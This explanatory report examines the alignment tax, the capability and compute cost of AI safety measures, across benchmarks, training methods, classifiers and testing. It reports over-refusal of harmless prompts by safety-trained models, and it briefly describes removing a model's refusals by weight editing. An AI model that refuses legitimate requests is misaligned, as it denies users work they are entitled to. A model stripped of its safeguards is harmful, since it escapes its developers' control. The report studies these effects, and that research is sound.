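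In the worked example, a better technique might lower C(y₁, s₁) from $95 million to $94 million, which would reduce the required overhead from $3 million to $2 million. If the developer changed nothing, its waste would rise from $2 million to $3 million, because a cheaper method would now be available. A bigger budget would instead raise s, and the developer would pay more overhead for more safety without necessarily wasting anything.

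Redwood's essay describes two situations in which a developer can be expected to stay on the frontier. In the first, the developer fully shares the concerns of the people who want more safety but is in a hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. It will choose the measures that reduce the most risk for each unit of usefulness lost. In the second, the developer cares less about the risks but makes concessions to people who care more, such as valuable employees who might leave. If those people can pick the measures themselves, up to a fixed total cost, they will pick the ones that add the most safety.

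Under other kinds of pressure, a developer may spend a great deal and end up with less safety than the same money could have bought. A developer that wants to quiet criticism from employees who haven't thought hard about safety will adopt the cheapest measures that quiet them. Outside risk assessors have to make arguments that their audience will accept, so the developer will work on what the assessors can defend in public. Lawmakers who require particular safeguards must choose them in advance, favour ones that an inspector can verify, and deal with company lobbyists who want to change the text.

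A rule that capped the risk itself, for instance at some percentage per year, would avoid the problem because the developer could choose the cheapest way to comply. Redwood's essay argues that such a rule is unlikely to work because AI companies will probably impose risks so high that governments would take far more drastic action if they believed the figures. On that view, a company that officially met the limit would probably have done so with an inaccurate assessment.

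This kind of waste can occur even in a perfectly run company. If the law demands a $5 million safeguard where a $3 million one would do as well, the company wastes $2 million, and only lawmakers can recover it. The company could truthfully say that it produced compliance at the lowest possible cost, and compliance would even pass the test of being something that outsiders want and can check. To find the waste, we have to list the thing that compliance is for as one of the products. Redwood's essay does this by defining safety, in these cases, as judged by the person who wants it and not by the developer.

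A drawback of that definition is that people who disagree about the risks will disagree about which developers are wasteful. An easily verified safeguard may also deserve some preference over a cheaper one that depends on the developer's good faith. The essay favours AI control, the study of safeguards that should work even if a model tries to subvert them, partly because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than they can evaluate alignment. If verification is worth something, some of the spending that looks wasteful pays for the ability to check.

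### Whether the tax can be negative

This report has so far treated safety as a cost, but the essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* proposes that some techniques make an AI system more capable because they make it safer. Its main example is RLHF. The leading laboratories all adopted it, probably less out of concern about catastrophe than because it made their models more useful, and the essay observes that GPT-4 is both safer and far more useful than its base model. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which RLHF weakened small models and improved large ones, just as simpler interventions had in tests by Askell and colleagues. That paper goes further, remarking that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability".

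The main objection, which a reader raised in the comments, is that a safety-trained GPT-4 should be compared with a GPT-4 trained by the same method only to be helpful. If the developer told raters to reward only helpfulness, instead of both helpfulness and harmlessness, the model would probably be at least as capable, and it would refuse fewer requests. The alignment tax measured against that model is therefore probably positive.

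The cost function leads to the same conclusion. C(y) is the lowest cost over all known methods, including the safe ones. Adding a safety requirement s can only rule methods out, so C(y, s) is never less than C(y), and the required overhead is never negative. If a safe method is the cheapest way to produce the capabilities, the overhead is zero, and even a developer with no interest in safety would use that method.

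Safety research can still produce a real benefit. When researchers discover a safety technique that also makes capabilities cheaper, C(y) falls for everyone. The tax is negative compared with the earlier methods, but the gain happens only once, because after every developer has adopted the technique, it becomes part of the baseline for judging the next safeguard. A second commenter pointed out that even a technique that raises capability carries a positive tax if the laboratory could have gained more capability by spending the money elsewhere. The essay's defenders replied that an alignment technique might sometimes be the best use of the money. In that case, the developer has a commercial reason to pay for it, and attributing its whole cost to safety would be arbitrary.

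Environmental economists had a similar argument in the 1990s. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) proposed what became known as the Porter hypothesis, that well-designed environmental rules can lead firms to innovations that repay some, all or even more than all of the cost of complying. The Robbins Company, a jewellery maker in Massachusetts, faced closure for breaking its discharge permits. It installed a system that purified and reused its plating water for $220,000, when a conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000. The new system saved more than $115,000 a year, and the cleaner water improved the plating.

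According to Ambec and Barla, one of the two main criticisms of the Porter hypothesis is that it requires firms to systematically overlook profitable opportunities, which economists would expect them to have taken already. Porter and van der Linde answered that firms have limited attention and poor information. When the US Environmental Protection Agency advised companies on efficient lighting, nearly 80 percent of the upgrades they reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not made them before. Leibenstein similarly reported that electric locomotives cut costs by 67 percent in American copper mines, but more than a decade after their introduction, fewer than a third of the locomotives in use were electric.

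Regulation does sometimes lead firms to savings they had missed, and the dispute is about how often. Palmer, Oates and Portney argued in *Tightening Environmental Standards* (1995) that savings large enough to repay the cost of regulation are special cases. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they cited American spending of $102 billion on pollution control in 1992, against estimated savings of less than $2 billion. Porter and van der Linde acknowledged that they had only case studies and that innovation does not always cover the full cost. Successful cases can show that a negative tax is possible, but the national figures are better evidence of what a typical measure costs.

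The case for a negative alignment tax also relies on selected successes, and AI developers may have missed fewer profitable improvements than the factories did. They compete hard on capability and adopted RLHF without any law requiring it. A safeguard that they adopt only under pressure is therefore less likely to pay for itself, although Leibenstein's copper mines are a reason not to rule it out.

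## Measuring the loss in a trained model

To divide a loss into its productive and allocative parts, a developer first has to know how the safety measure changed the model's abilities. Researchers express that change as points lost on a test or as extra compute, either at inference or during training. A loss that looks small in one unit can look large in another, and the result also depends on which model is the baseline.

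### Points on a test

The simplest unit is the drop in score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax this way:

tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here θ_pre is the pretrained model, θ_safe is the same model after safety training, and Φ is the score on a set of general tests.

A point does not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fit benchmark scores to an S-shaped curve:

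score = σ(α(c − d)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The model's capability is c, the benchmark's difficulty is d, and α describes how steeply scores rise with capability. If α = 2 and safety training lowers c by 0.5, the score falls from 50 to 27 percent on a benchmark where c equalled d, but only from 98 to 95 percent on an easier one where c was 2 above d.

Many benchmarks are now easy in this sense. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had become poor at telling the best models apart. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has a practical ceiling of about 93 percent because about 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025.

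Small drops may also be noise. If a model answers 80 percent of 500 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 points from sampling alone. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 2.5 points, or somewhat less if the researcher compares them question by question. A reported tax of one or two points is therefore hard to distinguish from noise without an error estimate, and most papers don't give one. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

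### Extra compute at inference

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike prefers to count the extra inference compute needed to restore the old score, because compute is easier to convert into money. One way to spend that compute is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the best. Always using best-of-2 doubles the compute, so Leike counts it as a 100 percent tax.

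His next example contains a slip. He counts best-of-4 on 10 percent of tasks as 4 × 10% = 40%. But the model would have written one of those four answers anyway, just as it would have written one of the two in best-of-2. If f is the share of tasks that get n answers, the tax is

T = f × (n − 1) = 0.10 × 3 = 30%

Average compute per task gives the same result: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. Leike's 40 percent would be right if the developer generated one ordinary answer, discarded it and then generated four new ones.

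The conversion also shows that the same gap in points can correspond to very different taxes. Suppose a baseline model solves 55 percent of tasks and the safer model solves 50 percent. Best-of-2 would raise the safer model to 75 percent, so using it on a fifth of the tasks closes the gap, and the tax is 20 percent. If the baseline solves 15 percent and the safer model 10 percent, best-of-2 raises the safer model to only 19 percent. The developer then needs it on 56 percent of tasks to close the same five-point gap, so the tax is 56 percent. Both calculations assume that attempts succeed independently and that the developer can recognise a correct answer. The second assumption is realistic for code that comes with tests and much less so for legal advice.

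If a developer pays for the extra answers, the loss is productive, because users get the old performance at a higher running cost. If the developer could restore the score for $3 million a year and chooses not to, it presumably thinks the lost performance is worth less than that. The restoration cost is then an upper limit on the loss, at least by the developer's own valuation. There is no such limit when the model lacks the knowledge, because a model that never learned any virology will not produce a good answer however many times it tries.

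### Extra compute in training

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. This sense of "loss" is unrelated to productive or allocative loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss as a measure of a raw model's ability to compress the information in text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

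It declines smoothly as training compute grows, which makes it possible to express damage as a compute slowdown. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train baseline models at several sizes and plot their pretraining loss on a subject against training compute, with both axes logarithmic.
2. Train a model with the safety measure, using compute F, and record its pretraining loss on the same subject.
3. Find the point on the baseline curve with that pretraining loss, and read off its compute, F₀.
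4. Divide: slowdown = F / F₀.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, do this by drawing straight lines between the baseline points. If the baseline follows a power law, so that pretraining loss is proportional to F^(−γ), the slowdown has a simple formula:

slowdown = (L₁ / L₀)^(1/γ)

L₁ is the pretraining loss with the safety measure, and L₀ is the baseline's loss at the same compute. With γ = 0.05, a loss 5 percent above the baseline's gives a slowdown of 1.05^20, or about 2.7. Because the exponent is so large, a 1 percent error in measuring L₁ changes the slowdown by about 22 percent.

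The ratio measures how much less compute the baseline recipe would have needed to match the safer model. It also gives how much more compute the safer recipe would need to match the baseline model if the slowdown is the same at every scale, but it underestimates that amount if the slowdown grows with scale. Researchers use the baseline curve anyway because they would otherwise have to train larger models with the safety measure.

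When the compute slowdown is the same for every subject, it leads directly to a productive loss. At a slowdown of 2.7, the baseline recipe would have produced the same model with 37 percent of the compute. On a $50 million training run, the other 63 percent costs about $31 million.

Pretraining loss is a seriously limited measure of the alignment tax because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses any gain or damage from that later stage. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from Kaplan's article, and the table lists them beside public capability estimates from Ho and colleagues. Anthropic's index is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

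| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal to 3.6 and 3.7 | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal to 3.5 and 3.7 | 133 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal to 3.5 and 3.6 | 140 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

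All seven models rank in the same order on both capability scales, although the public estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and o3 are for versions that reason at length before answering. Pretraining loss does not match that order. It hardly changed across the three Sonnets, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss among the OpenAI models but scores well below o3 on capability.

The public capability estimate rose by 0.41 between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Achieving that gain through pretraining alone would have taken about 11 times as much compute, based on Ho and colleagues' average estimate of how capability grows with compute. Their separate estimates for three model families give a range of 8 to 30 times. Safety training after pretraining could in principle reduce capability by a similar amount, but a comparison of pretraining losses would still show a slowdown factor of exactly 1, meaning no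 slowdown.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a safety-trained model gives a useful answer to 73 percent of a set of harmless requests. The table compares this model with three possible baselines, using invented scores.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Tax in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | 40 | −33 |
| Same model trained only to be helpful | 78 | 5 |
| Safety-trained model with its refusals removed | 75 | 2 |

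Comparing a trained model with the raw model means counting everything post-training achieved as a benefit of safety, as with GPT-4 in the case for a negative alignment tax. Leike reports that people significantly preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the raw 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had worked examples in its prompt. By that measure the tax is hugely negative. But Ouyang and colleagues also measured losses in translation against GPT-3, so the sign of the tax can depend on the test even when the baseline is the same. Leike cautions that the preference result leaves out content restrictions, which may carry their own tax.

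Researchers don't always use the baseline in their own definition. Sun and colleagues' formula starts from the pretrained model, but their experiments start from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. So they measure the loss from further safety training, on top of whatever those models had already received.

The easiest way to get a baseline for a model that somebody else trained is to remove its refusals after training. Refusals depend largely on one direction in the model's internal activity, and editing the weights to cancel that direction leaves most other abilities intact. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, edited four open-weight models this way. They then gave both versions of each model requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, and had another model judge which answer was more helpful. Their "safety cost" is the share of comparisons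 that the edited version won.

This baseline probably understates the tax. If safety training made a model worse at algebra, the edited version is just as bad at it, and the comparison shows no loss. Any harm from the editing lowers the baseline too. The method also requires access to the weights, which rules out most of the best commercial models.

To check their results, Yoon and colleagues trained a better-controlled pair of models from the base model Qwen3-8B-Base. Both were trained on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One was then trained on 20,000 more ordinary examples, and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. In English, the loss from safety training was 57.9 percent, close to the 57.4 percent they had found by editing a larger Qwen3 model to remove its refusals. In Chinese, the results differed more, with a loss of 41.5 percent for the matched pair and 55.6 percent for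 the edited model.

The models also differ in size and training, so the choice of baseline may not be the only reason for that gap. Yoon and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger model's developer having aligned it intensively in Chinese. The 41.5 percent figure also does not establish a negative tax, because the judge could declare a tie.

The right baseline for splitting the loss is the model the developer would otherwise have built. For safety training, this is usually the helpful-only model trained with the same budget, and for a data filter it is an unfiltered model with the same post-training. Outsiders can rarely build either. Yoon and colleagues point out that full retraining is prohibitively expensive and that developers keep their safety data private, so a baseline outsiders built themselves would also differ from the released model in other ways.

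Yoon and colleagues also had to decide what to hold equal in the matched pair. They trained both versions on 80,000 examples, so the safer one had 20,000 fewer ordinary examples. They could instead have added the safety examples to the full 80,000, which would have preserved more helpfulness but cost more to train. Depending on this choice, the same safety data can mainly change the mix of capabilities or mainly raise the cost of training.

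### Overall scores contain prices

A single index cannot show whether a loss is productive or allocative. Three models built on the same budget, with invented scores, illustrate the problem. The first is the baseline, the second is worse at biology and better at coding but still on the production frontier, and the third is slightly worse at everything.

| Model | Coding | Biology | Index with equal weights | Index with coding counted double |
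|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Changed mix | 76 | 58 | 67 | 70 |
| Uniformly weaker | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

With equal weights, the changed mix and the uniformly weaker model get the same score, so an observer would conclude that both developers had become less efficient. If coding counts double, the index shows no loss from the changed mix. The weights set how much a point of biology is worth relative to coding, which is one point in the first index and half a point in the second.

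The weights in most capability indices were not chosen to reflect the value of each ability. Ho and colleagues, for example, fitted an S-shaped curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

Their formula also implies that the weights change as models improve. With the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes held fixed, a small change in score s on a benchmark moves the fitted capability in proportion to α × s × (1 − s). A benchmark on which the model scores 98 percent therefore has about a thirteenth of the weight of an equally steep one on which it scores 50 percent. If virology tests become easy for new models, the weight on virology falls towards zero, however much vaccine researchers value that skill.

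Pretraining loss also has weights, which depend on the text used to measure it. OpenAI recently published loss figures for 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). A filter that removed medicine from the training data might barely affect such figures. Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, so outsiders cannot work out its weights.

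Some averages even include safety scores. Sun and colleagues report that their training method raised the "average gain" of one Qwen model from 33.98 to 42.74 percent compared with ordinary safety training. Four of the ten tests in their comparison measure safety, so a higher average could reflect more safety, a smaller tax or both. Their plot of safety against general capability is more useful because it shows the two separately.

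A single index predicts most results well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' index accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation. But differences in capability mix appear in its prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. The effect of a narrow safety measure would also appear in these errors, provided that the benchmarks cover the subject it removed.

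### The moving frontier

An otherwise good comparison is misleading if the two models come from different dates, because training methods improve over time. Suppose a developer trains a model with new safeguards six months after its previous model, uses the same amount of compute and gets the same scores. The developer might report no alignment tax, even though the new model should have scored higher without the safeguards.

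Ho and colleagues estimated how much better from a simple relationship:

c = k × log F + b

F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, based on three families of Llama models, is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. If progress is even over the year, the monthly factor is 6^(1/12) ≈ 1.16, so one month's progress has the same effect as about 16 percent more compute.

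To correct a slowdown for progress at a rate of g per year over t years, multiply:

corrected slowdown = observed slowdown × g^t

In the six-month example, the observed slowdown is 1 and the corrected slowdown is √6, or about 2.4. Conversely, a safety measure that requires 10 percent more training compute sets a developer back by about 19 days of progress. This gives a rough way to convert between compute and delay, which Leike counts separately.

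The correction is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold improvement per year, depending mostly on which Llama family they used to estimate k. Over six months, the corrected slowdown could therefore be anywhere from a factor of 1 to 7.

Recent data also suggest that the rate of algorithmic progress may not be steady. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss, on a logarithmic scale, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute and better data also lower pretraining loss, so algorithmic progress has not necessarily sped up sevenfold, but the finding suggests that corrections based on older models may be too small.

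Progress also differs between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress on the public capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. An analyst who applied an industry-wide correction to Anthropic in early 2025 would have counted improvements that its models had not yet shown, and could have wrongly attributed the difference to safety.

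Outsiders also have to guess F. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 operations, far below outside estimates. Overestimating F by a factor of two doubles the calculated slowdown.

### Two runs at equal compute

A developer could avoid most of these problems by training two models at the same time, with the same compute and methods apart from the safety measure. It would repeat this at several scales and calculate a slowdown for each subject. With equal compute, a uniformly weaker model can't be the result of a decision to train a smaller one. The compute for the safety measure itself, such as running a filter over the data, has to come out of the same compute budget.

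An invented set of results might look like this:

| Subject | Slowdown, small models | Slowdown, medium models | Slowdown, large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cell biology | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Virology | 4 | 12 | 40 |

Every subject in a column is slowed by at least the smallest slowdown in that column. Here the smallest is 1.2, so the baseline recipe could have matched or beaten the safer model in every subject with 83 percent of the compute. The other 17 percent is a productive loss, provided the developer could have removed the surplus biology capability without giving up anything else. The additional slowdown in virology and cell biology is a change in the mix of capabilities, which still has to be valued.

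Rathi and Radford made this kind of comparison at small scale, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data, then measured pretraining loss separately on medical, biological and other academic texts. For the largest models, their best filter produced a more than 7,000-fold slowdown in medicine with little damage elsewhere. The effect grew with scale, so testing only small models would have understated it.

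They also varied how much text the filter removed, from 3 to 50 percent, and compared filters that delete whole documents with filters that delete individual words or parts of words. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the finer filter did less damage to biology knowledge. Comparing methods helps to separate waste from required overhead, because any damage that a better method avoids was unnecessary.

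Rathi and Radford found that models below their largest size were too weak for exam questions to be informative, so they measured only pretraining loss at those sizes. They also tested their largest models on medical exams and open-ended health questions, partly because one version of their filter acts directly on pretraining loss and could make results on that measure look better than they should.

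Measuring the loss from safety training after pretraining requires a different pair of models. Both would start from the same pretrained model and receive equal post-training compute, but one would be rewarded only for helpfulness and the other for safety as well. The developer would then compare their scores on tasks. At full scale, the developer would have to pay for a second frontier model it does not intend to sell, so estimates for the largest models will usually be extrapolated from smaller ones.

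## Safety measures that raise the cost of the same capabilities

Developers usually intend safety training, output filters and pre-release tests to make a model safer without changing what it can do. If they fully succeeded, the whole loss would be productive. But most of these measures also change the mix of capabilities, sometimes in areas nobody thought to check.

### Losses from post-training

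Ouyang and colleagues compared two remedies for the abilities that InstructGPT lost. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning sharply reduced the reward for answers people liked, and it never fully restored the scores on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP. Mixing in pretraining text worked better, reducing the declines on every test. At one setting, it reversed the declines on both reading tests with very little loss of reward. InstructGPT itself still trailed GPT-3 on those tests and on translation.

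The extra training was a small productive loss. The rest of the loss was a change in the mix of capabilities, which may have mattered little to OpenAI's customers. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of their use of its models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses in reasoning models. The researchers fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open model that had already learned to reason at length, on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short stock line of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain has much longer reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

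| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain as well | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal instead | 32.5 | 0.8 |

The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so its direct cost was very small. But the DirectRefusal model did worse on all three tests than the model had done before its reasoning training. A developer satisfied with those scores could have skipped the reasoning training. If safety isn't counted as an output, these tests suggest that everything the developer spent on the reasoning training was a productive loss.

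Huang and colleagues concluded that there seemed to be an "unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety. Their comparison can't establish that, because SafeChain preserved more reasoning but also left the model far less safe. Using SafeChain on another reasoning model, LIMO32B, does look like plain waste, because the model then answered 16 fewer of 198 science questions correctly and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

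### What a repair proves

A better method shows how much of an earlier loss was waste, but only if the model it produces is at least as safe.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the training data caused much of the damage. Safety examples often come from a different model, so training on them pulls the target model away from its own way of reasoning and writing. The researchers therefore have the target model restate each example in its own words before it is trained on them. They keep the original if the restatement runs past 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or comments on the task instead of doing it.

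They tested this on s1.1-7B, which averaged 57.8 percent on four reasoning tests and 38.3 percent on three safety tests before any safety training.

| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, restated data | Safety, original data | Safety, restated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |

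R1-ACT gives the cleanest comparison because all three safety scores were identical. Training on the original data lowered the reasoning score by 36.7 points, and restating the data recovered 21.2 of them, so at least 58 percent of the loss was unnecessary. That level of safety therefore requires a loss of at most 15.5 points.

A developer could have avoided much of this waste without a new method by training on the original STAR-1 data instead of the original R1-ACT data. STAR-1 produced the same average safety and nearly twice the reasoning score. DirectRefusal shows the largest recovery in reasoning, but the result is less clear. Restating that dataset lowered the model's score on a test of disguised harmful requests from 98.8 to 91.2 percent, so the model may have regained some of its reasoning ability by becoming less safe.

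Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, and that its reasoning declined as they added more of the original safety data. Some of the damage may therefore come from training on more safety data than necessary.

These losses are in test points, and none of the experiments estimated the waste in dollars. To do that, a developer would have to use the better recipe to build a cheaper model that is only as good as the damaged one, then calculate the saving.

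### Steering the training step

Sun and colleagues change how the model learns from the safety data, not the data itself. Each training step calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how to adjust every parameter. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, removes the part of the gradient from the safety data that would interfere with general abilities.

To find that part, they calculate gradients on small sets of general examples, about 200 for each kind of ability. If u is one such direction, scaled to length 1, and g is the safety gradient, the corrected gradient is

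g′ = g − (g·u)u

In two dimensions, if the safety gradient is g = (3, 4) and the protected direction is u = (1, 0), then g·u is 3, and removing the component along u leaves a corrected gradient of (0, 4). Training still applies the part of the safety step that does not affect the protected ability. With several protected abilities, the method removes the component along each independent direction. It recalculates those directions every few steps because they shift as the model changes. The protection is approximate because it holds exactly only for very small steps.

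The strongest evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, trained by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. With projection, all four safety scores and four of the six other scores were higher than without it, while the remaining two were roughly half a point lower. Ordinary safety training had reduced accuracy on SimpleQA, a difficult test of factual recall, from 3.33 to 1.57 percent, and projection restored it to 3.35 percent. Projection also returned a graduate-level science score to its original level. Most of the damage that projection repaired was therefore waste, although the model remained 3.5 points below its starting level on AdvGLUE, a test using deliberately altered text.

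With supervised fine-tuning, projection also restored several abilities, but two of the four safety scores fell, one of them from 64.2 to 57.6 percent. That result fails the equal-safety test, even with a higher overall average.

In the supervised experiment, projection lengthened safety training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in general examples, a method similar to InstructGPT's remedy, took 4 hours 5 minutes and did worse than projection on nine of the ten tests. A developer that still relied on mixing in this setting would train for longer and get a model that was less safe and, on most tests, less capable.

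Projection also requires the developer to choose which capabilities to protect. When Sun and colleagues protected only helpfulness, factual recall recovered very little. Factual recall did recover when they protected only truthfulness, but the model became worse at following instructions. A developer that leaves Thai or organic chemistry out of the reference examples has no particular reason to expect those abilities to survive.

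*SAVeR²*, from a separate group (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar projection only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict, and it also trains on reasoning problems alongside the safety data. Its 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 percent, while its average on mathematics, coding and general knowledge slipped from 65.5 to 64.8. The projection may account for only a little of this result. Without it, the model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 percent on a 500-question mathematics test, a gap that sampling error could explain.

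The paper describes this as "effectively eliminating the safety tax", but the claim holds only for the reasoning tests. Before safety training, the model refused 4.7 percent of a set of harmless prompts designed to look suspicious. Afterwards it refused 47.7 percent, and the safety scores suggest that this was the same version whose reasoning had stayed intact. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced false refusals to 22.3 percent but lowered the safety score by about three points. The model could still do the mathematics, but safety training had changed the product by making it less willing to answer some legitimate questions.

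### Safety text in pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, moved part of the safety work to pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1 percent artificial documents, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent in a set of two-choice scenarios, and from 40 to 6 percent in other scenarios for which the team had written no documents.

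Each training run took about 20,000 chip-hours, so adding 1 percent more text is a small productive loss of roughly 200 chip-hours, plus the compute needed to generate the documents. The effect on abilities was uneven. The table gives percentage scores, after identical post-training, for a model trained without the documents and two trained with them. The model in the last column was trained on them only in a final stage covering about 1 percent of training.

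| Test | No added documents | Added throughout | Added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 55 | 63 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 36 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53 | 51 | 47 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| Average of all seven tests | 49 | 45 | 47 |

Adding the documents at the end used about a tenth as much artificial text and was nearly as safe, with 15.2 percent misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent for the other version. It also reduced capabilities less on average. If that two-point difference matters little, most of the extra documents were wasted. But the late version lost more general knowledge, so the timing of a safety measure may affect which capabilities it reduces.

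The evidence for that is weak because pretraining was too expensive to repeat, and without repeated runs nobody can tell how much the scores vary by chance. Tice and colleagues also point out that the creators of the original training text had tuned it on several of these tests, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores. Training a control model with the same amount of neutral text would show whether the safety content contributed to the loss.

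### Classifiers that check every exchange

A classifier that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous answers doesn't alter the model itself, so its costs are easier to isolate. Anthropic published such a system in 2025 and a successor in 2026. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives these figures:

| System | Extra compute | Refusals of harmless queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38 percentage points more than without it |
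| 2026 | about 1% | 0.05% |

The percentages depend on the conversations and on the model that the classifiers protect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the earlier system's overhead from 1,000 randomly sampled exchanges on Anthropic's chat service, which averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. The 1 percent figure for the newer system assumes traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, while the refusal rate comes from a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A classifier of a given size would add a larger percentage overhead to a smaller model.

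Anthropic first made its classifiers more accurate by having them read each answer together with the question, which increased compute by 50 percent. It then reduced compute by first running a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model has already calculated while writing its answer. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

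Only exchanges that the probe flags go to the more compute-intensive classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the complete system uses a fortieth of the compute it would take to run the question-and-answer classifier on every exchange.

The newer system also resists attacks better, according to Anthropic. A developer that still accepted the older system's 23.7 percent overhead would therefore be wasting nearly all of it. In early 2025, before anyone had built the more efficient system, much more of that overhead was necessary.

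Refusals of harmless queries are a small allocative loss. The earlier system blocked about 38 of every 10,000 harmless queries, and the newer one blocks about 5. Both systems screen for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so these refusals probably affect chemists and biologists far more than people asking for recipes, a difference that an average over all traffic hides.

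### Testing and delay

Testing a model doesn't change its abilities, so the staff time and compute used for testing are productive losses, unless the results lead the developer to retrain the model or withhold part of it.

Anthropic reports that its newer classifiers underwent more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which testers try to break through a safeguard. That is about 42 weeks of full-time work for one person, or about two weeks for a team of 20. Anthropic doesn't say over what period the work took place or whether it delayed a release.

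Testing delays a release only if it finishes after everything else. If testing takes ten weeks and other preparations, done at the same time, take nine, the delay is one week. More testers can shorten some of this work, but tests of the final model can't start until that model exists.

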